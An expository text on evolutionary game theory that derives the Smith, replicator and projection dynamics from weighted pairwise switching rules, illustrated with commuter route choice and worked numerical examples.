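# Smith, Replicator and Projection Dynamics as Choices of Revision Protocol

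## Populations, payoffs and rules for switching strategy

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviour changes in large populations whose members repeatedly face the same strategic situation. The field began in biology in the early 1970s, when John Maynard Smith used game theory to explain why animals often settle conflicts by ritual display. In his models, a strategy was an inherited behaviour, and a payoff was the animal's success in surviving and reproducing. Economists took up the models in the late 1980s and gradually reinterpreted them so that people choose their strategies, and a strategy spreads because people switch to it. Sandholm (2007) points out in *Evolutionary Game Theory* that the biological and economic interpretations sometimes lead to the same equation. Transport scientists also developed closely related models, in which the strategies are roads.

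Three of the standard equations, the Smith, replicator and projection dynamics, come from nearly identical switching rules. Commuters choosing a route to work can illustrate how a rule for individuals becomes an equation for a population.

### Commuters as a population game

Many people drive from Home to Work every morning. Each picks a route, and the driving time depends on the route and on how many others use the same roads. *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) opens with this example of a population game. Such games suit settings with many agents, where no single agent has much effect on the rest and outcomes depend on how many agents use each strategy, not on who they are.

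Because it doesn't matter which commuter uses which route, the share of commuters on each route is enough to describe the population. If $x_i$ is the share on route $i$, the list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is the population state. The simplex is the set of all such lists whose shares are nonnegative and sum to one. It is a line segment for two routes and a triangle for three, with corners where everyone takes the same route. Every route has some users in the interior of the simplex, while at least one has none on the boundary.

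The payoff $F_i(x)$ is what an agent using strategy $i$ earns when the population state is $x$. For a commuter, it is the negative of travel time. In Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's 1956 congestion model, a route is a set of road links, the delay on each link depends on the total traffic using it, and the delay on a route is the sum of the delays on its links. Drivers on two routes that share a bridge therefore slow each other down.

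Suppose drivers choose among three routes that share no road. Route 1 takes $10 + 40x_1$ minutes, route 2 takes $20 + 20x_2$, and route 3 takes $40 + 10x_3$. If the shares of drivers $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the drives last 34, 26 and 41 minutes, and anyone on route 1 could save about eight minutes by moving to route 2.

A Nash equilibrium is a state $x$ in which every strategy in use earns the highest available payoff, so $x_i > 0$ implies $F_i(x) \ge F_j(x)$ for every $j$. Nobody can then gain by switching alone. In the example, this happens when half the commuters take route 1 and half take route 2. Both drives take 30 minutes, and no one uses route 3, which would take 40. An unused strategy can earn as much as those in use, but not more. Every population game with continuous payoffs has at least one Nash equilibrium.

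Many games in the literature come from random matching instead. Agents meet in pairs, and the entry $A_{ij}$ of a payoff matrix $A$ is what a user of strategy $i$ earns against a user of $j$. A random opponent uses $j$ with probability $x_j$, so the expected payoff of strategy $i$ is

$$F_i(x) = \sum_j A_{ij}x_j, \qquad\text{or, for all strategies at once,}\qquad F(x) = Ax.$$

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, suppose half the population plays Rock, a quarter Paper and a quarter Scissors. Rock then earns zero on average, Paper earns 1/4 and Scissors −1/4. Payoffs from matching are always linear in the shares. The delays in the commuting example fit this form, since the constant 10 equals $10(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$. Delays on real roads generally can't be represented by a matrix, because traffic on a link flows freely until the link fills up and then slows sharply.

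### Occasional and short-sighted revision

The usual argument that the commuters will be at a Nash equilibrium assumes that they know a great deal. According to Sandholm's *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics* (2009), each driver would need to know all the available routes and the delay on each for any pattern of traffic, and would have to anticipate correctly what all the other drivers will do. Around 1950, John Nash suggested a way to avoid this difficulty, which he called the "mass-action" interpretation. Under it, participants don't need this knowledge and only gather experience of how well the various strategies do.

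Evolutionary models develop this suggestion by describing how agents adjust. They assume inertia, meaning that agents only occasionally consider switching, and myopia, meaning that when they do, they respond to current conditions without forecasting. Each assumption makes the other easier to accept. If other drivers change their habits slowly, today's fast route will probably still be fast next week, so a driver gains little by looking ahead. Both assumptions are plausible for activities that get only part of people's attention, but less so elsewhere. For example, the models do not cover a commuter who hears that a bridge will close next month and changes route in advance. Matsui and Matsuyama's 1995 model keeps inertia but gives agents perfect foresight.

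### Random clocks and the revision protocol

To represent inertia, the model gives each agent an imaginary alarm clock, independent of everyone else's, and the agent reconsiders its strategy only when the clock rings. The times between rings follow an exponential distribution with rate $R$, so an agent gets $R$ chances to revise per unit of time on average, and the time it has already waited does not affect how much longer it must wait. With 10,000 commuters and a rate of one ring per month, about 330 people reconsider on a typical day. The exponential clock is more a modelling convention than a finding about people, and *Population Games With Erlang Clocks* (2022) proposes a more general process for the revision times.

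A revision protocol determines how agents switch strategies when their clocks ring. For each population state and each pair of strategies, it gives the rate $\rho_{ij}$ at which an agent using $i$ switches to $j$. When the clock of a driver on route $i$ rings, the driver moves to route $j$ with probability $\rho_{ij}/R$ and otherwise stays on route $i$. $R$ must be at least as large as the total rate at which an agent leaves any strategy, or the probabilities would add up to more than one. Increasing $R$ further does not affect the switching rates. For example, doubling it gives agents twice as many chances to switch but halves the probability that they take each one.

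The choice of protocol also determines how much agents need to know. Sandholm calls a protocol reactive if the switch rates depend on the game only through current payoffs, so agents don't have to reason about what would happen in other states. The least demanding reactive protocols use a single payoff, either the agent's own or that of the strategy the agent is considering. Others use both, and more demanding ones use the payoffs of all strategies. He suspects that requiring agents to know the average payoff in the whole population is too demanding for most applications. Comparing the payoffs of two strategies is easier. For example, a commuter can compare two routes by trying the other one for a morning or asking a colleague who drives it.

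### From individual switches to an equation

Let $N$ be the number of agents and $x$ the current state, and consider a short stretch of time $dt$. Strategy $i$ has $Nx_i$ users. Together their clocks ring about $Nx_iR\,dt$ times, and a fraction $\rho_{ij}/R$ of those rings leads to a switch to $j$. The expected number of switches from $i$ to $j$ is therefore

$$N x_i R\,dt \times \frac{\rho_{ij}}{R} = N x_i\,\rho_{ij}\,dt,$$

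and the clock rate has cancelled. Summing over all destinations $j$ gives the number of agents who leave $i$. The arrivals follow from the same formula with the roles exchanged: $Nx_j\rho_{ji}\,dt$ agents come from each strategy $j$. Subtract departures from arrivals, divide by $N$ to turn numbers into shares, and divide by $dt$ to get a rate of change:

$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j x_j\,\rho_{ji}(x) \;-\; x_i \sum_j \rho_{ij}(x).$$

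This differential equation is the mean dynamic. The dot over $x_i$ stands for its rate of change, the first term is the inflow to strategy $i$, and the second is the outflow.

The share $x_i$ multiplies the outflow from $i$ under every protocol, because only agents using $i$ can leave it. For the same reason, the shares $x_j$ multiply the inflows from each $j$. But $x_i$ appears as a factor in the inflow to $i$ only if the protocol includes it, for instance because drivers learn about a route by meeting people who use it.

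The 60–30–10 state shows the effect of the factor. Suppose that each driver on route 1 switches to route 2 at a rate of 0.2 per month, that each driver on route 3 switches to route 2 at 0.3 and to route 1 at 0.1, and that there are no other switches. Each driver on route 3 is more likely to move to route 2 than a driver on route 1 is, but the flow from route 1 is four times as large ($0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ against $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$) because route 1 has six times as many drivers. Route 1 loses 0.12 and gains 0.01, so its share falls at a rate of 11 percentage points a month. Route 2's share rises at 15 points a month, and route 3's falls at 4.

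Those three changes sum to zero because every agent who leaves one strategy joins another. A strategy with no users has no outflow, and its inflow cannot be negative, so its share cannot fall below zero. Solutions of the mean dynamic therefore never leave the simplex.

*Mean Dynamics*, a chapter of an online textbook on agent-based models, writes the equation differently. Its outflow is $x_i$, with time measured so that each agent revises once per unit on average. Agents who reconsider but keep their strategy are counted in both the outflow and the inflow, so they cancel out.

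### How closely a population follows the equation

The mean dynamic describes expected change. Actual commuters switch at random moments, and the shares move in jumps of $1/N$. In 1970 Kurtz, in *Solutions of ordinary differential equations as limits of pure jump markov processes*, proved the general theorem that connects the two. Let $X^N_t$ be the random state of a population of $N$ agents at time $t$, and let $x_t$ be the solution of the mean dynamic from a state $x_0$. Suppose that the equation is smooth enough, in a sense made precise below, and that the population's starting state approaches $x_0$ as $N$ grows. Then for any finite time $T$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$,

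$$\lim_{N\to\infty} P\Big(\sup_{0\le t\le T} \big|X^N_t - x_t\big| < \varepsilon\Big) = 1.$$

By the law of large numbers, a large enough population stays within $\varepsilon$ of the solution until time $T$ with probability close to one. The 10,000 commuters make about 330 revisions in a day, which together can shift a route's share by little more than three percentage points. The 330 people therefore decide under nearly the same conditions, and the randomness in their decisions largely averages out.

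Kurtz's theorem does not specify how large a finite population must be for the equation to approximate it well. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, proved that over a fixed horizon $T$ the probability of the population straying more than $\varepsilon$ from the equation's solution is at most a multiple of $e^{-c\varepsilon^2N}$, where $c$ is a positive constant, once $N$ is large enough. This is consistent with simulations by Grassi (2026), in *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games*, in which errors shrank like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so that four times as many agents halved the error. Kara and Martins (2023), in *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability*, derived a bound with explicit constants, but the population size it requires grows exponentially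 with $T$. Because this is a worst-case bound, a real population may well follow the equation for longer than it implies.

If $T$ goes to infinity while $N$ stays fixed, the approximation can fail altogether. Suppose dissatisfied drivers change routes only by copying a randomly chosen colleague. Eventually chance empties one of the routes, and then there is nobody left on it to copy. Benaïm and Weibull show that a finite population of this kind settles permanently on a single strategy with probability one, and this can happen even where the equation settles at a state with several strategies in use. Under a protocol that always gives every switch a positive probability, the population instead visits every possible state infinitely often, including states far from the equation's solution.

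These failures may take a very long time to occur. The time a population spends near a stable state of the equation grows exponentially with $N$, and Benaïm and Weibull concede that for large populations the eventual escape may matter little in practice. They also prove that in the long run a large population spends almost all its time near states that the equation's solutions keep returning to, such as rest points and closed cycles, so the equation is still informative about the long run even though it no longer gives the population's path.

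The smoothness condition is Lipschitz continuity, which means that, for some constant $K$, moving the state by a small distance changes the right-hand side of the equation by at most $K$ times that distance. It also ensures that exactly one solution starts from each state. The rule "always take the fastest route" violates this condition because a few extra cars can change which route every revising driver chooses. Roth and Sandholm extended the theorem in 2013 to cover such jumps, using a generalised equation that allows a set of possible directions at a single state. The projection dynamic raises a similar difficulty at the boundary of the simplex, where its individual switch rates can grow without bound.

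Widening route 2, or replacing the commuters with people playing Rock-Paper-Scissors, changes the payoffs. The protocol, which turns payoffs and shares into switch rates, can stay the same, and applying it to the new game produces a new differential equation. A protocol therefore assigns an equation to every game, and Sandholm calls this assignment a "deterministic evolutionary dynamic". Comparing protocols means comparing these assignments, since two protocols may take a population to the same equilibrium on one road network but to quite different behaviour in another game.

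## One pairwise switching rule and three weights

In the 60–30–10 state, moving to route 2 would save about eight minutes for a driver on route 1 and 15 for a driver on route 3, who could also save seven by moving to route 1. A simple way to turn these savings into switch rates is to make each rate proportional to the saving. Let $[d]_+$ be the positive part of a number $d$, which is $d$ itself when $d$ is positive and zero otherwise. The rule is then

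$$\rho_{ij} = a_{ij}(x)\,[F_j(x) - F_i(x)]_+ .$$

Nobody moves to a strategy with an equal or lower payoff. The switch weight $a_{ij}(x)$ determines how strongly a user of strategy $i$ responds to a given gain from switching to strategy $j$. It can depend on the population state but not on payoffs. With payoffs in minutes and time in months, a weight of 0.01 means that a driver who could save ten minutes on another route moves there at a rate of 0.1 per month.

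Three choices of weight give three well-known equations. A constant weight gives the Smith dynamic, which M. J. Smith used in 1984 to study traffic on road networks. The weight $x_j$, the popularity of the target strategy, gives the replicator dynamic, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in biology in 1978. The weight $1/(nx_i)$, where $n$ is the number of strategies, gives the projection dynamic, which Nagurney and Zhang brought into transport science in the 1990s. This weight is large when few agents share one's current strategy.

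The replicator and projection equations are older than the switching rules that generate them. Helbing and Schlag proposed the replicator's rule in the 1990s. *The Projection Dynamic and the Geometry of Population Games* (Lahkar and Sandholm, 2008) introduced the first such rule for the projection dynamic. A companion paper, *The Projection Dynamic and the Replicator Dynamic* (Sandholm, Dokumacı and Lahkar, 2008), introduced the simpler version with the weight $1/(nx_i)$.

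### Deriving the three equations

Putting the weighted rule into the mean dynamic gives

$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j x_j\,a_{ji}\,[F_i - F_j]_+ \;-\; x_i\sum_j a_{ij}\,[F_j - F_i]_+ .$$

The first sum is the inflow from strategies that pay less than $i$, and the second is the outflow to strategies that pay more. Under the Smith dynamic all the weights equal one, so they simply disappear:

$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j x_j\,[F_i - F_j]_+ \;-\; x_i\sum_j [F_j - F_i]_+ .$$

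This does not simplify further. The inflow contains the shares of the other strategies, while the outflow contains the share of $i$.

For the replicator dynamic, $a_{ij} = x_j$ and therefore $a_{ji} = x_i$. The product $x_ix_j$ now appears in both sums, and the positive parts can be combined. For any number $d$, $[d]_+ - [-d]_+ = d$, because one of the two terms is always zero. Hence

$$\begin{aligned}
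\dot{x}_i &= \sum_j x_jx_i\,[F_i - F_j]_+ - x_i\sum_j x_j\,[F_j - F_i]_+ \\
&= x_i\sum_j x_j\big([F_i - F_j]_+ - [F_j - F_i]_+\big) \\
&= x_i\sum_j x_j\,(F_i - F_j) \\
&= x_i\Big(F_i - \sum_j x_jF_j\Big).
\end{aligned}$$

The last step holds because the shares sum to one. The sum in the bracket is the average payoff in the population.

For the projection dynamic, $a_{ij} = 1/(nx_i)$ and $a_{ji} = 1/(nx_j)$. Each share in the mean dynamic meets its own inverse and cancels:

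$$\begin{aligned}
\dot{x}_i &= \sum_j \frac{x_j}{nx_j}\,[F_i - F_j]_+ - x_i\sum_j \frac{1}{nx_i}\,[F_j - F_i]_+ \\
&= \frac1n\sum_j\big([F_i - F_j]_+ - [F_j - F_i]_+\big) \\
&= \frac1n\sum_j (F_i - F_j) \\
&= F_i - \frac1n\sum_j F_j .
\end{aligned}$$

This derivation works only in the interior of the simplex, since $1/(nx_i)$ has no value when $x_i = 0$.

Sandholm and colleagues point out that under the replicator dynamic, a strategy's percentage growth rate $\dot{x}_i/x_i$ equals its payoff minus the average payoff over agents. Under the projection dynamic, its absolute growth rate $\dot{x}_i$ equals its payoff minus the average payoff over strategies, so a route with three drivers counts as much in that average as one with three thousand.

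| Dynamic | Switch weight $a_{ij}$ | Flow weight $m_{ij} = x_ia_{ij}$ | Equation for $\dot{x}_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | $1$ | $x_i$ | $\sum_j x_j[F_i - F_j]_+ - x_i\sum_j[F_j - F_i]_+$ |
| Replicator | $x_j$ | $x_ix_j$ | $x_i\big(F_i - \sum_j x_jF_j\big)$ |
| Projection (interior) | $1/(nx_i)$ | $1/n$ | $F_i - \frac1n\sum_j F_j$ |

### Flow weights and their symmetry

The third column of the table explains why two of the equations simplify. The switch weight $a_{ij}$ describes one agent. The flow of the whole population from $i$ to $j$ is $x_i\rho_{ij} = m_{ij}[F_j - F_i]_+$, where $m_{ij} = x_ia_{ij}$ is the flow weight, and the mean dynamic becomes

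$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j\Big(m_{ji}\,[F_i - F_j]_+ - m_{ij}\,[F_j - F_i]_+\Big).$$

Suppose that the flow weight is the same in both directions, $m_{ij} = m_{ji}$. Then the two positive parts for each pair of strategies combine as before, and

$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\,(F_i - F_j).$$

The replicator weight $x_ix_j$ and the projection weight $1/n$ are symmetric in this way. The Smith weight is not, because $m_{ij} = x_i$ while $m_{ji} = x_j$.

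By itself, the mean dynamic multiplies a strategy's outflow, but not its inflow, by the strategy's own share $x_i$. The Smith rule keeps this asymmetry. The replicator rule removes it by multiplying the inflow by $x_i$ as well, and the projection rule removes it by cancelling $x_i$ from the outflow. Sandholm and colleagues call the resulting property inflow-outflow symmetry.

With symmetric flow weights, the positive part in the switching rule isn't necessary. Suppose agents leave $i$ for $j$ at the rate $x_j(K - F_i)$, where $K$ is a constant above every payoff, so that dissatisfied agents switch without checking whether the new strategy has a higher payoff. The flow from $i$ to $j$ is $x_ix_j(K - F_i)$ and the return flow is $x_ix_j(K - F_j)$, so the difference is $x_ix_j(F_j - F_i)$, which is the replicator's net flow. Replacing $x_j$ by $1/(nx_i)$ in this rule gives the projection dynamic.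 If the weight is constant, however, the net flow is $x_i(K - F_i) - x_j(K - F_j)$, and $K$ cancels only when $x_i = x_j$.

### Three strategies, three directions

The shares stay at $x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, but the strategies now earn payoffs $F = (1, 2, 4)$. Strategy 3 has the highest payoff and the smallest share. An agent gains 1 by switching from strategy 1 to strategy 2, gains 3 by switching from 1 to 3, and gains 2 by switching from 2 to 3. Multiplying each gain by its flow weight gives the flows.

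| Switch | Gain | Smith | Replicator | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.18 × 1 = 0.18 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.06 × 3 = 0.18 | 1/3 × 3 = 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 | 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 |
| Change in $x$ | | (−2.4, 0, 2.4) | (−0.36, 0.12, 0.24) | (−4/3, −1/3, 5/3) |

All three dynamics move agents away from strategy 1 and towards strategy 3. They differ in their effect on strategy 2, whose share stays constant under the Smith dynamic, grows under the replicator dynamic and shrinks under the projection dynamic. In each case, strategy 2 receives agents from strategy 1, who gain 1 by switching, and loses agents to strategy 3, who gain 2.

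Under the Smith dynamic, each flow is proportional to the number of agents who might leave. Strategy 1 has twice as many users as strategy 2, but its users have half as much to gain from switching, so the flows into and out of strategy 2 are equal. The number of agents using strategy 3 does not affect either flow.

Under the replicator dynamic, the popularity of the target strategy matters. Both of strategy 2's flows contain its own share $x_2$, so comparing its gain with its loss means comparing $x_1 \times 1 = 0.6$ with $x_3 \times 2 = 0.2$. Strategy 2 gains more than it loses because few agents use strategy 3, so few others can learn about it by meeting them. Under the projection dynamic, the shares drop out and the flows depend only on the payoff differences, 1 and 2, so strategy 2 loses twice as much as it gains.

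The averages lead to the same conclusion. Strategy 2 earns 2, which is more than the average payoff across agents (1.6) because most agents play the worst strategy. But it earns less than the average payoff across strategies (7/3).

Such a disagreement requires at least three strategies. As Sandholm notes, with two strategies payoffs alone determine the direction of motion, since the population can only move along a line segment. The weights then affect only the speed. If strategy 1 earns $d$ more than strategy 2, its share grows at the rate $x_2d$ under the Smith dynamic, $x_1x_2d$ under the replicator dynamic and $d/2$ under the projection dynamic.

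### Why the Smith equation changes form

The Smith equation can also take the form $\dot{x}_i = \sum_j g_{ij}(F_i - F_j)$, but the weight $g_{ij}$ must then depend on payoffs. Chow, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Population games and Discrete optimal transport*, set it equal to the share of whichever strategy in the pair pays less:

$$g_{ij} = \begin{cases} x_j & \text{if } F_j < F_i,\\ x_i & \text{if } F_i < F_j. \end{cases}$$

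Only the users of the worse-paid strategy want to move, so only their number matters. When two strategies pay the same, the choice of weight doesn't matter because it multiplies a payoff difference of zero. Their own model adds random noise to payoffs and lets agents switch only between neighbouring strategies. It reduces to the Smith dynamic when there is no noise and all strategies are neighbours.

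When two strategies swap places in the payoff ranking, the weight for that pair changes from one share to the other. In the example, hold everything fixed except $F_2$. While strategy 2 earns between 1 and 4,

$$\dot{x}_2 = 0.6\,(F_2 - 1) - 0.3\,(4 - F_2),$$

so each extra unit of payoff raises its growth by 0.9. Of this, 0.6 comes from users of strategy 1, who join faster, and 0.3 from its own users, who leave more slowly. Once $F_2$ passes 4, nobody leaves strategy 2 any more, and the users of strategy 3 start to join it. The equation becomes

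$$\dot{x}_2 = 0.6\,(F_2 - 1) + 0.1\,(F_2 - 4),$$

and an extra unit is worth only 0.7. If $F_2$ is below 1, strategy 2 is the worst and has no inflow, and each unit is worth 0.6. Growth itself doesn't jump when the ranking changes, since the flow between two strategies shrinks to zero as their payoffs become equal. Only the slope changes. With three strategies, there are six possible rankings and so six versions of the Smith equation.

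At these shares, the corresponding slope is 0.21 for the replicator dynamic and 2/3 for the projection dynamic, regardless of how the payoffs rank. Each slope is the sum of the flow weights of the two pairs that include strategy 2 ($0.18 + 0.03$ and $1/3 + 1/3$). Under both dynamics, shortening a route by a minute therefore has the same effect on its growth whether the route is currently the fastest or the slowest.

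Because the symmetric equations are linear in payoffs, the effects of separate parts of a payoff add. If a commuter's payoff is the sum of a travel-time term and a toll term, the replicator motion at any state is the sum of the motions that each term would produce alone. The same holds for the projection dynamic in the interior. It generally fails for the Smith dynamic, because a toll may reverse the ranking of two routes.

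With random matching, the interior projection equation is linear in the population state $x$ as well as in payoffs, so it has explicit solutions. The Smith equation is quadratic in the shares for each ranking of payoffs, and the replicator equation is cubic.

### A family with two exponents

The three weights belong to a larger family in which the two popularities enter as powers:

$$a_{ij} = x_i^{\,r}\,x_j^{\,s}.$$

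The exponent $r$ describes how an agent's switching rate depends on the popularity of its current strategy, and $s$ describes how that rate depends on the popularity of the target strategy. The Smith dynamic has $(r, s) = (0, 0)$, the replicator dynamic has $(0, 1)$, and the projection dynamic has $(-1, 0)$ with an additional constant factor of $1/n$.

The flow weight is $m_{ij} = x_i^{\,r+1}x_j^{\,s}$, so the ratio of the weights in the two directions is

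$$\frac{m_{ij}}{m_{ji}} = \left(\frac{x_i}{x_j}\right)^{r+1-s}.$$

This equals one at every interior state exactly when $s = r + 1$. The replicator and projection exponents satisfy this condition, but the Smith exponents do not. Speeding up or slowing down the whole population can't make the Smith weights symmetric, because a common factor doesn't change the ratio $x_i/x_j$.

Setting $s = p$ and $r = p - 1$ gives all the symmetric members. This is the protocol $x_i^{p-1}x_j^{p}[F_j - F_i]_+$ that Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Riemannian Game Dynamics*, use for what they call the $p$-replicator dynamics. The flow weight is $(x_ix_j)^p$, and the symmetric formula gives

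$$\dot{x}_i = x_i^{\,p}\sum_j x_j^{\,p}(F_i - F_j).$$

They then divide the right-hand side by $\sum_k x_k^{\,p}$, which changes the speed but not the direction of motion, and obtain

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i^{\,p}\left(F_i - \frac{\sum_j x_j^{\,p}F_j}{\sum_k x_k^{\,p}}\right).$$

Each strategy's payoff is still compared with an average, and $p$ controls how much more weight popular strategies get in that average. At $p = 1$ the divisor is the sum of the shares, which is one, and the equation is the replicator dynamic. At $p = 0$ every strategy counts equally and the divisor is $n$, which is the source of the $1/n$ in the projection weight. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm leave this factor out of their switching rule and account for the resulting change of speed. *Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes it in the rule.

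In the example, strategy 2's growth has the sign of $x_1^{\,p} \times 1 - x_3^{\,p} \times 2$, which is positive when $6^p > 2$. Strategy 2 therefore shrinks for $p$ below about 0.39 and grows for larger values. At $p = 2$ the divided equation gives approximately $(-0.094, 0.067, 0.027)$. The middling strategy 2 grows more than twice as fast as strategy 3, the best one, because squaring the shares gives strategy 3's tenth of the population very little weight.

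The symmetry also holds for weights that are not built from powers of the $x_i$. Wang and colleagues restate a more general result of Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, which covers weights $a_{ij} = A_iA_j/x_i$, where the positive quantities $A_i$ may depend on the state. The flow weight is then $A_iA_j$, which is the same in both directions. Choosing $A_i = x_i^{\,p}$ recovers the $p$-replicator family. In general, the $A_i$ describe how easily the population can change its use of each strategy.

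A symmetric flow weight doesn't have to be a product either. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm also discuss a nested replicator dynamic, in which agents sometimes compare their strategy only with similar ones. Suppose routes 1 and 2 both follow the motorway, route 3 uses back roads, and drivers make half of their comparisons within their own group and half with the whole population. The flow weight between the two motorway routes rises from 0.18 to 0.19, while the weights between the groups fall by half, to 0.03 and 0.015. With the example's payoffs, the motion becomes $(-0.28, 0.16, 0.12)$. Route 2 now grows faster than the better-paying route 3, because drivers on route 1 compare their route with route 2 more often.

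### Shifting and rescaling payoffs

All the rules so far use differences between payoffs, so adding the same amount to every strategy's payoff does not affect them. If every commuter must pay the same parking fee, nobody has a new reason to change routes. The amount can also vary with the population state. For example, if all drivers use one car park that fills up faster when more of them arrive by route 1, everyone's cost depends on $x_1$, but the differences between routes stay the same.

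In a matching game, this corresponds to adding a constant to one column of the payoff matrix. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, a 2013 paper, contains the short proof. Adding $t$ to every entry of column $k$ gives every strategy an extra $x_kt$, which cancels in the difference between any two payoffs. It also cancels in the difference between a payoff and the population average, because the average rises by $x_kt$ too. A toll on route 1 alone, however, changes two of the three payoff differences.

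Multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant $\lambda$ multiplies every switch rate by $\lambda$, so the population follows the same path $\lambda$ times as fast. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) includes a numerical check of this for the replicator dynamic. For payoff matrices that differed by a factor of 100,000, the directions of motion at 2,000 random states agreed to within $4 \times 10^{-14}$. So if multiplying the payoffs makes a real population move in a different direction from the same state, its members aren't following a rule of this kind with fixed weights.

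Scaling payoffs leaves the joint path unchanged only if everyone's payoffs are scaled by the same factor. *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* (2013) considers a model with two payoff matrices, $X$ and $Y$. Adding a different constant to each matrix doesn't alter the dynamics, but multiplying them by different factors does. If only one group's payoffs grow tenfold, its speed of adjustment relative to the other group's also grows tenfold, and their joint path changes.

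A nonlinear transformation of payoffs can change the direction of motion even when it preserves their ranking. Taking base-two logarithms of the payoffs 1, 2 and 4 in the example gives 0, 1 and 2. The ranking is the same, but switching from strategy 2 to strategy 3 now raises the payoff by the same amount as switching from strategy 1 to strategy 2, instead of twice as much.

| Payoffs | Smith | Replicator | Projection |
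|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 4) | (−2.4, 0, 2.4) | (−0.36, 0.12, 0.24) | (−4/3, −1/3, 5/3) |
| (0, 1, 2) | (−1.8, 0.3, 1.5) | (−0.3, 0.15, 0.15) | (−1, 0, 1) |

Strategy 2 now grows under the Smith dynamic and stays constant under the projection dynamic. Under the replicator dynamic, it previously grew half as fast as strategy 3 and now grows equally fast.

Nash equilibria are less sensitive, because whether a state is an equilibrium depends only on which strategies earn the most there. Any strictly increasing transformation of the payoffs therefore leaves the equilibria unchanged. To predict the population's path, a modeller also has to decide how much larger one gain is than another. For commuters, this means deciding whether a 20-minute saving moves people twice as strongly as a 10-minute one, or whether drivers barely notice small delays but try hard to avoid long ones.

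### Comparing speeds

In the example, strategy 1 loses users at a rate of 2.4 under the Smith dynamic and 0.36 under the replicator dynamic. This nearly sevenfold difference depends partly on the weight 1 in the Smith rule, which is only a convention. If agents picked one of the three strategies at random before comparing payoffs, the natural weight would be 1/3, and the Smith dynamic would be a third as fast.

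The dynamics can be compared on equal terms by matching their speeds at the state where all strategies are equally popular. There the Smith and projection weights both equal one, the replicator weight is $1/n$, and all three dynamics point in the same direction. For the payoffs 1, 2 and 4, the Smith and projection dynamics both give $(-4/3, -1/3, 5/3)$, and the replicator dynamic gives a third of that. Multiplying the replicator weight by $n$ therefore makes the three identical at this state. Alternatively, dividing each dynamic by the sum of its three flows equalises total switching at the state under study. These sums are 3 for the Smith dynamic, 0.42 for the replicator and 2 for the projection dynamic.

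| Rate at which strategy 1 loses users at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Smith | Replicator | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as given | 2.4 | 0.36 | 1.33 |
| Same speed when all shares are equal | 2.4 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Same total switching at this state | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The replicator dynamic is the slowest of the three under the first two conventions and the fastest under the last. For a given number of switches, it removes the most agents from strategy 1, because fewer of its switches are between strategies 2 and 3.

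## The Smith dynamic: comparing payoffs with any alternative

The constant-weight rule began as a model of traffic. In *The Stability of a Dynamic Model of Traffic Assignment* (1984), Michael Smith, a mathematician at the University of York, described drivers who switch to routes with lower travel costs. He proved that traffic converges to the set of Wardrop equilibria if the model puts no explicit limit on how much traffic a road can carry and if costs are monotone. A Wardrop equilibrium is the transport scientists' name for a Nash equilibrium of the route-choice game.

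Monotone costs satisfy, for any two traffic patterns $x$ and $y$,

$$\sum_r (x_r - y_r)\,\big(c_r(x) - c_r(y)\big) \ge 0,$$

where $c_r$ is the cost of route $r$. Roughly, the routes that gain traffic become costlier relative to those that lose it. Game theorists call the corresponding games contractive. The three commuting routes meet the condition because they share no road and each gets slower as its own traffic grows, which makes the sum $40(x_1-y_1)^2 + 20(x_2-y_2)^2 + 10(x_3-y_3)^2$. The condition can fail at a junction where drivers from a side road must give way, since extra traffic on the main road may delay the side road much more than the main road itself.

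*A route-swapping dynamical system and Lyapunov function for stochastic user equilibrium* (Smith and Watling, 2016) describes the behaviour in the 1984 model as pairwise swaps from costlier to cheaper routes. In the 60–30–10 state, with a weight of 0.01, 4.8 per cent of all drivers move from route 1 to route 2 each month ($0.01 \times 0.6 \times 8$). Another 1.5 per cent move from route 3 to route 2, and 0.7 per cent move from route 3 to route 1.

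### Drawing an alternative from a list

The constant weight has a simple interpretation as a decision procedure. When a driver's clock rings, the driver picks one route from a list of all $n$ routes, each with equal probability, and compares its travel time with that of the current route. If the new route is faster, the driver switches with a probability of $\kappa$ for every minute saved. With clocks that ring at rate $R$, the switch rate is

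$$\rho_{ij} = R \times \frac1n \times \kappa\,[F_j - F_i]_+ ,$$

so the weight is $R\kappa/n$. Three routes, two rings a month and $\kappa = 0.015$ give the weight of 0.01. A driver on route 3 who draws route 2 could save 15 minutes and switches with a probability of 22.5 per cent. The constant $\kappa$ must be small enough to keep this probability below one for every possible gain. The largest gain here is 40 minutes, which arises when everyone is on route 3 and route 1 is empty, and the probability is then 60 per cent.

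The draw must not depend on how popular each strategy is. Anderson (2025), in *Choice Paralysis in Evolutionary Games*, describes several dynamics using a "reference" distribution, from which agents draw the strategies they consider. For pairwise comparisons of Smith's kind, this distribution is fixed over time and typically uniform, while for the replicator dynamic it is the population state itself. A fixed distribution need not be uniform. If road signs make drivers consider the motorway twice as often as the back roads, the motorway has twice the weight, and that weight stays the same as traffic moves.

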